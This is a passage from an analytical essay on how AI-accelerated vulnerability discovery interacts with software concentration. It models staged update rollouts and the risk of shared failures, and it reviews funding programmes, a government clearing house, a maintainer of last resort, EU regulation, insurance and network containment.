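Let q be the chance that an update fails everywhere, h the daily chance of a mass attack on unpatched machines, and d the number of days the supplier waits. Assume that a bad update and a mass attack cost the same, and that waiting always reveals a bad update. Sending the update to everyone at once carries a risk of q. Waiting replaces this with a risk of about h × d. So waiting pays only if:

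h × d < q, or d < q/h

If q is 0.1% and h is 0.02%, the supplier can wait up to five days. If AI raises h to 0.2%, the limit falls to half a day.

The size of the first group doesn't change this limit if harm is proportional to the number of machines. When 1% of machines go first, waiting protects the other 99% from a bad update and exposes the same 99% to attack. The other assumptions matter more:

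| Assumption | Limit if h is 0.02% | Limit if h is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 5 days | 12 hours |
| Waiting reveals only half of bad updates | 2.5 days | 6 hours |
| A mass attack costs ten times as much as a bad update | 12 hours | 72 minutes |

These values of q and h are invented, and q may be much lower for some updates. A CrowdStrike executive told Congress in 2024 that the company sent out 10 to 12 content files a day. If each had a 0.1% chance of failing everywhere, the company would have about four such failures a year. When q is lower, there is also less to gain from waiting, so the time worth waiting is shorter.

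But even a short wait can prevent the worst accidents. CrowdStrike's file crashed machines almost at once, and Cloudflare noticed its mistake within minutes. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of those 8.5 million machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. Failures that take longer to appear are harder to catch. The defect in Microsoft's network fix caused a global outage months after the company began installing it, so waiting five days instead of half a day might not have revealed it.

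The daily chance of attack also changes over time. If nobody knew about a flaw before the patch came out, attackers need time to build an exploit, and Shehada and Qian's successful agents took a median of 14.3 hours. The first few hours are then relatively safe, and a supplier can use them for a staged rollout. If attackers are already using the flaw, h is high from the start and the supplier may be right to skip some stages. Attackers can also be among the first to receive the update, so a slow rollout gives them more time to attack everyone still waiting for it.

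Customers face a similar choice when they decide whether to install an update immediately. Each would like somebody else to try it first, but if they all wait, nobody discovers any problems with it. A supplier avoids this free riding if it chooses which customers get the update first. Official deadlines also limit how long customers can wait. Garrity reports that CISA now recommends patching the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days. That leaves time for testing but would be too slow if h had really risen to 0.2%.

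AI may also raise the risk from updates by making them more frequent. If each update has a 0.1% chance of failing everywhere, a program with monthly updates has about a 1.2% chance of such a failure in a year, and one with weekly updates has about a 5% chance. That 5% matches the yearly chance of failure in the earlier comparison of one codebase with ten. An owner could therefore remove most of its program's vulnerabilities and still leave users no safer from a simultaneous failure. Smaller updates may each be safer, which would reduce this effect. But hurried or AI-written patches may be less safe, and Kroah-Hartman warns that even the best models are wrong a quarter of the time.

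### Do large suppliers handle updates better?

A large supplier can learn more from a staged rollout than a small one can. Suppose a bad update crashes one machine in 1,000. If a supplier with 8.5 million machines sends it to 1% of them, about 85 will crash, which should be easy to notice. If a supplier with 10,000 machines does the same, only 100 receive the update, and there is about a 90% chance that none crashes. The small supplier could use a larger first group, but then a more serious fault would affect a larger share of its customers.

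Large suppliers can also afford engineers who watch for problems around the clock, but how easily somebody can undo an update may matter more than the size of the company that sent it. A two-person project would find it hard to match Cloudflare's 25-minute recovery. However, Cloudflare was quick mainly because it controlled the servers and could reverse the change from one place. CrowdStrike was also a large company, yet its customers had to repair many of their own machines that the update had stopped from starting.

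Despite their resources, neither company used its safeguards everywhere. CrowdStrike tested new versions of Falcon thoroughly but released its content files all at once, and Cloudflare had a system for releasing changes gradually but bypassed it for some settings. Both made an exception for changes that had to go out quickly to stop attacks, and AI is making such changes more common.

When a large supplier does fail, more machines are affected. If ten suppliers had each served a tenth of CrowdStrike's customers, a mistake like this one would have crashed about 850,000 machines, and repair staff and spare aircraft elsewhere might have been free to help. But ten suppliers would also have had ten chances to make the mistake. Under the earlier model, a single supplier causes less harm overall only if it makes fewer such mistakes than the average rival, and it must make far fewer if harm grows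 faster than the number of machines.

Nobody knows whether large suppliers are that much more careful. Failures at small suppliers, like attacks on them, get little attention, so researchers can't easily compare how often large and small suppliers send out bad updates or how long their customers take to recover.

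## Can the security gains be had without the concentration?

Small projects could repair their software faster without losing users to a larger rival if somebody else paid for some of the work. A popular codebase would also be less dangerous if its failures couldn't spread as far. People have tried or proposed several measures, which deal with different parts of the problem:

| Measure | Problem it addresses | Who bears the cost | Main objection |
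|---|---|---|---|
| Grants for audits and repairs | Small projects can't afford the fixed costs | Mostly technology companies | The money runs out but new flaws keep appearing |
| A clearing house for reports | Maintainers get duplicates and can't tell what is urgent | Governments or industry groups | A central list of unpatched flaws attracts attackers |
| A maintainer of last resort | Nobody repairs abandoned code | Companies that use the code | One organisation controls updates to many programs |
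| Legal duties for software makers | Makers don't pay for all the harm their flaws cause | Makers and their customers | Small makers find the duties harder to afford |
| Containment and fallback systems | One failure stops everything | Each organisation that uses the software | Barriers don't stop every kind of failure |
| Open interfaces | Users can't easily leave a dominant product | Makers | Users may stay anyway |

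### Paying for audits and repairs

Alpha-Omega, a fund within the Linux Foundation, pays for security work on open-source projects. In 2025 it invested $5.8 million in 14 projects and completed more than 60 audits and other engagements, according to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The investment averaged about $414,000 per project, far more than the price of an AI search for vulnerabilities. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced another $12.5 million from AI and technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

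Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in usage credits, compared with $4 million in cash donations. Anthropic gave $2.5 million of the cash to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, as Zemlin explains. Credits help most with finding flaws, but many maintainers are short of people to fix them, and by November only 12% of the flaws reported to open-source projects had a recorded patch. Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them.

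Drupal shows what paying for people can achieve. It is free software for building websites and a smaller competitor of WordPress. Alpha-Omega funded a team of part-time security engineers to work beside Drupal's volunteers for six months. In five months the project managed 256 AI-assisted security advisories, according to a headline from Alpha-Omega (2026). Few volunteer teams could have handled 50 advisories a month alone, though the number of advisories isn't the number of flaws fixed.

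Even with this help, AI produced findings faster than volunteers could check them (The DropTimes, *Drupal Association Reports First Six Weeks of AI Security Initiative*). The engineers also built tools the volunteers can keep using after the grant ends. One sorts about 40,000 old security emails and flags duplicates, using a downloadable model so the messages stay private (Alpha-Omega).

Other grants have gone to Hex, the package collection for Erlang and related programming languages. *Hex.pm Security Audit* (Meadows-Jönsson and Männchen, 2026) describes Hex's first comprehensive outside audit, which two security firms carried out with Alpha-Omega's money. A further grant pays for AI searches of the 1,000 most-used Hex packages, but only for a few months. The languages' users must pay for the work themselves after that, according to the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *Defending our ecosystem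 against AI threats* (2026). Since better models keep finding flaws that earlier ones missed, a project that can afford only one search will fall behind again.

Funders also tend to start with popular code. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most Glasswing partners could affect more than 100 million people. Prioritizing such code is sensible, but it could widen the gap between popular codebases and their rivals.

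Suppose one codebase runs on 80% of machines and a rival on 20%. Each has an independent 5% chance of failing in a year, and the loss is again $1,000 million × S², where S is the share of machines that fail. An audit that halves the leader's chance of failing cuts the expected loss from $34.8 million to $18.4 million. If the rival would survive without an audit, giving it a similar one saves another $1.2 million. But if the rival would otherwise close and its users would move to the leader, the expected loss without the second audit would be $25 million, so auditing the rival saves $7.8 million.

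Funders can therefore do the most good by supporting the leading project first, then rivals that might otherwise disappear. Some grants already support alternatives. For example, Alpha-Omega helped with an audit of Mbed TLS, an encryption library that many small devices use instead of OpenSSL.

### Gold Eagle

A clearing house collects reports of flaws, removes duplicates and passes the rest to people who can act on them. President Trump ordered one created in June 2026, and the government launched it in mid-July as Gold Eagle, under the Treasury Department. It uses VINCE, a reporting system that the CERT Coordination Center already ran.

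In the earlier example of a hundred people searching one codebase, removing duplicates would have spared the maintainers about 4,000 of the 5,000 reports. But the clearing house can remove duplicates only if people send their reports there first, and participation is voluntary. Dan Lorenc, who runs Chainguard, expects most people to keep going straight to the software's maker (Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026). CISA says Gold Eagle should supplement private efforts rather than replace them (GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*).

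Companies may also hesitate to take part. A lawyer quoted in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) warns that reporting its flaws could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits.

The White House (2026) says Gold Eagle uses the government's existing resources, which keeps the cost down but may make it slow. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that the CERT Coordination Center lacked the funding for the analysts it would need. Without them, reports could wait for weeks or months, while attackers could find the same flaws with their own models.

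Moussouris also warned that attackers would want to steal such a large collection of unpatched flaws. A clearing house can therefore create a dangerous kind of concentration even if everyone keeps using different software. The clearing house could limit the damage from a theft by storing the most sensitive reports separately and deleting exploits it no longer needs.

The White House said at launch that Gold Eagle had begun to receive reports, but didn't say how many. A month later its value was still unclear, and no figures have been published on how many flaws it has helped to fix. Moussouris urged the government to record how long repairs took before the programme started, since otherwise nobody could tell whether it helped.

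### A maintainer of last resort

Neither grants nor a clearing house can help if a project has nobody to receive the money or the reports. In Chainguard's *The hardest fork*, Lorenc guesses that ordinary disclosure can work for at most half of open-source projects. For the rest, he proposes a single trusted "maintainer of last resort", which would fork the code (maintain its own copy) and publish repaired versions. He warns that otherwise several companies may publish competing forks of the same library, and users won't know which fixes each one contains.

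Lorenc has a commercial interest in this. He writes that he founded Chainguard to do such work as a business, and companies worried about abandoned code are natural customers. But he wants a neutral organisation to take on the role, and a non-profit has since done so.

In June the Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites, with Chainguard, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and other companies as founding members. These members contribute money or engineers, and Alpha-Omega provides initial funding. Akrites (2026) describes four stages in its work: receiving reports, checking them and removing duplicates, repairing the flaws, and coordinating disclosure.

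Some open-source developers feared that Akrites would take over any project that repaired flaws too slowly. Wheeler (2026), in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, replied that it would act as maintainer of last resort only for packages with no active maintainer. Wheeler works for the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites.

Repairing an abandoned library can preserve variety, because its users don't have to switch to its most popular rival. But they still need to receive the repaired version, which may not happen automatically if the fork has a new name. SecurityWeek reports that the founders plan to judge their success by how many systems install the patches, rather than how many patches they publish. That is the right test, but there are no public results yet.

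An attacker who took over such an organisation could send malicious updates to every package it maintained. Suppose 1,000 packages each have a separate maintainer, and each maintainer has an independent 1% chance of letting an attacker in during a given year. Attackers would take over an average of ten packages a year. If one organisation with the same 1% chance maintains them all, the average is still ten, but attackers take over all 1,000 packages at once about once a century. If harm grows with the square of the number taken over in a year, the expected harm is about 90 times as large with one organisation as with separate maintainers.

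This comparison is too harsh on Akrites, because abandoned packages would often have no maintainer otherwise. Akrites could also reduce the risk by giving different people control of different packages, requiring two people to approve each release, and handing a package back when a suitable maintainer appears. An attacker who compromised one person could then reach few packages, if any.

Other organisations are also doing this kind of work. IBM and Red Hat have committed $5 billion to securing open-source software through Project Lightwell, according to a SecurityWeek headline, and Chainguard has created a project called Athena. They may duplicate some of each other's work, but an attack on one needn't stop the others.

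### Do new rules favour large software makers?

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. It requires makers to design products securely, list their components, and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

Only part of the law applies so far. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. They must give more details within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027, so it is too early to know whether the law makes software safer or drives small makers out of the market.

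Much of this work is a fixed cost, like an audit, so it burdens small makers most. But the law lets small companies use simpler documents and doesn't fine them for missing the 24-hour deadline. Makers of most ordinary products can also assess their own compliance instead of paying an outside body.

Other parts of the law could lower costs for small open-source projects. A maker that finds a flaw in a library it uses will have to tell the library's maintainer and share any fix it has written. Makers could still free-ride by letting others search for flaws.

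People who publish open-source software without a commercial purpose don't have a maker's duties. The law has a separate category, "open-source software steward", for organisations such as foundations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited flaws in software they help to develop. Stewards can't be fined for breaking these rules.

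Chainguard's Lorenc argues that governments can't regulate people around the world who give code away, so they should regulate how companies use the code instead. The EU has mostly done this, since its heaviest duties fall on companies that sell products.

The law could still make libraries more concentrated. Makers will have to check the components they use, and a library backed by a foundation will usually be easier to check than one maintained by a single volunteer. The European Commission can create voluntary programmes that certify the security of open-source software. If small projects could get certificates cheaply, every maker could rely on the same check instead of repeating it or choosing a better-known library.

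### What financial supervisors and insurers do

Banks depend on many of the same programs and suppliers, so a failure at one supplier can threaten the whole financial system. In a June 2026 International Monetary Fund note, Adrian and colleagues argue that the main danger from AI is the speed at which attackers can find and use flaws in shared technology, more than new kinds of attack. They ask authorities to map common dependencies and rehearse failures that hit many banks together, including the effects on payments and lending.

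The note describes a trade-off in relying on small suppliers. In poorer countries, banks often buy specialised software from small companies, which can be slow to release patches. But Adrian and colleagues write that AI may be less effective at attacking such software. A country that replaced it with a popular product might get faster patches but more attacks.

Adrian (2026), who co-wrote the note, warned against concentration more directly in July. *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* advises authorities to avoid policies that favour a few approved AI providers, even unintentionally. If a supervisor accepted security audits from only one or two AI models, for example, every bank would have a reason to use those models and might miss flaws that other models would find, as Echo's test suggests. A better rule would specify how thorough an audit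 must be and let banks choose the tools.

Some financial supervisors now oversee important technology suppliers directly. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks and insurers must keep a register of their technology contracts and plan how they would leave suppliers that support important functions. In November 2025 European authorities named 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as critical to the financial system.

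This oversight makes a failure at a large supplier less likely, but it doesn't make banks use different suppliers. A register of contracts can also omit shared code. Two banks may have different suppliers that use the same free library, and neither bank has a contract with its maintainer. Adrian and colleagues want firms' incident reports to help authorities find common flaws and shared software. Such reports could eventually provide data on r, the correlation between failures.

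Insurers mostly protect themselves by limiting what they will pay. Since March 2023 Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. The insurer Chubb has sold policies with separate limits for widespread events, and has offered terms that gradually reduce cover if a client leaves a known flaw unpatched for more than 45 days. Those terms give clients a reason to patch, but clients still bear much of the cost of a very large failure.

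Insurers can also pass some of the risk to investors. In January 2023 the insurer Beazley arranged a $45 million bond whose investors would lose money if claims from a cyber catastrophe exceeded $300 million. Later bonds have been larger but are still small compared with the $5.4 billion that the CrowdStrike failure may have cost large American companies.

Charging clients for shared dependencies would do more to encourage variety. The insurer in the earlier example needs $11 million available if its 100 clients' losses are independent and $100 million if all the clients fail together. It expects $5 million in claims. If keeping each additional dollar available costs it 10 cents a year, it has to charge each client about $56,000 in the independent case and $145,000 in the shared one. A client that chose different software from the others would add little to the insurer's losses in the worst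 year, so the insurer could offer it a price close to $56,000.

To do this, the insurer would have to know which code its clients run, including libraries the clients may not know they use. A less careful competitor could also ignore the risk and charge everyone $56,000 until a shared failure bankrupted it.

### When does containment protect more than variety?

Containment limits how much of an organisation one failure can stop. A company can divide its network into separate parts, give each program only the access it needs, and check identities before letting anyone move between parts. Adrian and colleagues recommend these controls and acknowledge that they can be costly and difficult to introduce, but don't estimate the cost.

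A company with a limited budget may have to choose between containment and a second system. Suppose it has a 5% chance each year of a break-in that stops all its machines and costs $100 million. Its expected loss is $5 million a year. If the cost grows with the square of the share of machines stopped, running a second, independent system with the same risk on half the machines reduces the expected loss to about $2.6 million.

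For the same money, the company could divide its network into ten equal parts. If the barriers hold, a break-in stops one part and costs $1 million. If they fail, it stops everything. Let w be the share of break-ins in which the barriers hold:

expected loss = $5 million × (1 − 0.99w)

| Share of break-ins in which the barriers hold | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|
| 0% | $5.0 million |
| 25% | $3.8 million |
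| 48% | $2.6 million |
| 65% | $1.8 million |
| 90% | $0.5 million |

Containment is therefore the better choice if the barriers hold in more than about 48% of break-ins. Provos estimated that three automatic rules would have impeded around 65% of the incidents he studied. This suggests that 48% is achievable for ordinary attacks, although impeding an attack isn't the same as confining it to a tenth of a network. If harm rises only in proportion to the number of machines stopped, the case for containment is stronger, because a second system then doesn't reduce the average harm.

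Variety works better than barriers against failures that reach every part of the network separately. Slammer could attack any vulnerable server reachable from the internet, and CrowdStrike's faulty file arrived through a channel that every customer trusted. Barriers between a company's own machines do little in such cases, while a second system can keep half of the machines running. Barriers may therefore be the best choice for a company's everyday risks but give society less protection against the largest simultaneous failures.

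A fallback system can help with both. It might be a paper procedure, a card terminal that stores payments until the network returns, or a simple program that handles only a hospital's most urgent work. If the loss grows with the square of the share of work that stops, a fallback that keeps 28% of the work going during a total failure is as valuable as a second independent system on half the machines. The fallback will often be cheaper too, because it has to do only the most important jobs.

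The fallback must not share the main system's weakness. A spare server running the same software may crash from the same faulty update, and an attacker who can reach the backups may destroy them too. Staff also need to practise using the fallback, because a hospital can't run on paper procedures that nobody remembers.

### Making it possible to leave

An open interface is a published set of rules for how programs exchange data or work together. If rival products follow the same rules, a customer can change products without rewriting everything connected to the old one. The 2003 proposal to make Microsoft publish how its programs communicate included this idea.

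The EU now applies a similar idea to cloud computing. Since September 2025 its Data Act has required cloud providers to help customers move to a competitor, and from January 2027 they can no longer charge for the switch. This could weaken the advantage of a large provider that keeps its customers mainly because leaving is expensive.

Published standards alone may not be enough to make rival products work together. Opera's engine could follow web standards and still fail on sites that developers had tested only in WebKit, so rival products also need shared compatibility tests. Passing the same tests doesn't make products independent, however. The different distributions of Java pass many of the same tests, but they didn't protect anyone from Java4Shell because they contained the same faulty code. Open interfaces make variety possible, but somebody still has to write and maintain a separate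 program.

They are also of limited use in an emergency if the customer has never tried the alternative. A bank can't safely move its accounts to a new database in an afternoon, even if both databases accept the same commands. But it could keep a small working copy on the second database and test it regularly. That would cost less than running both systems in full, and would give the bank a fallback and a practical way to leave its supplier.
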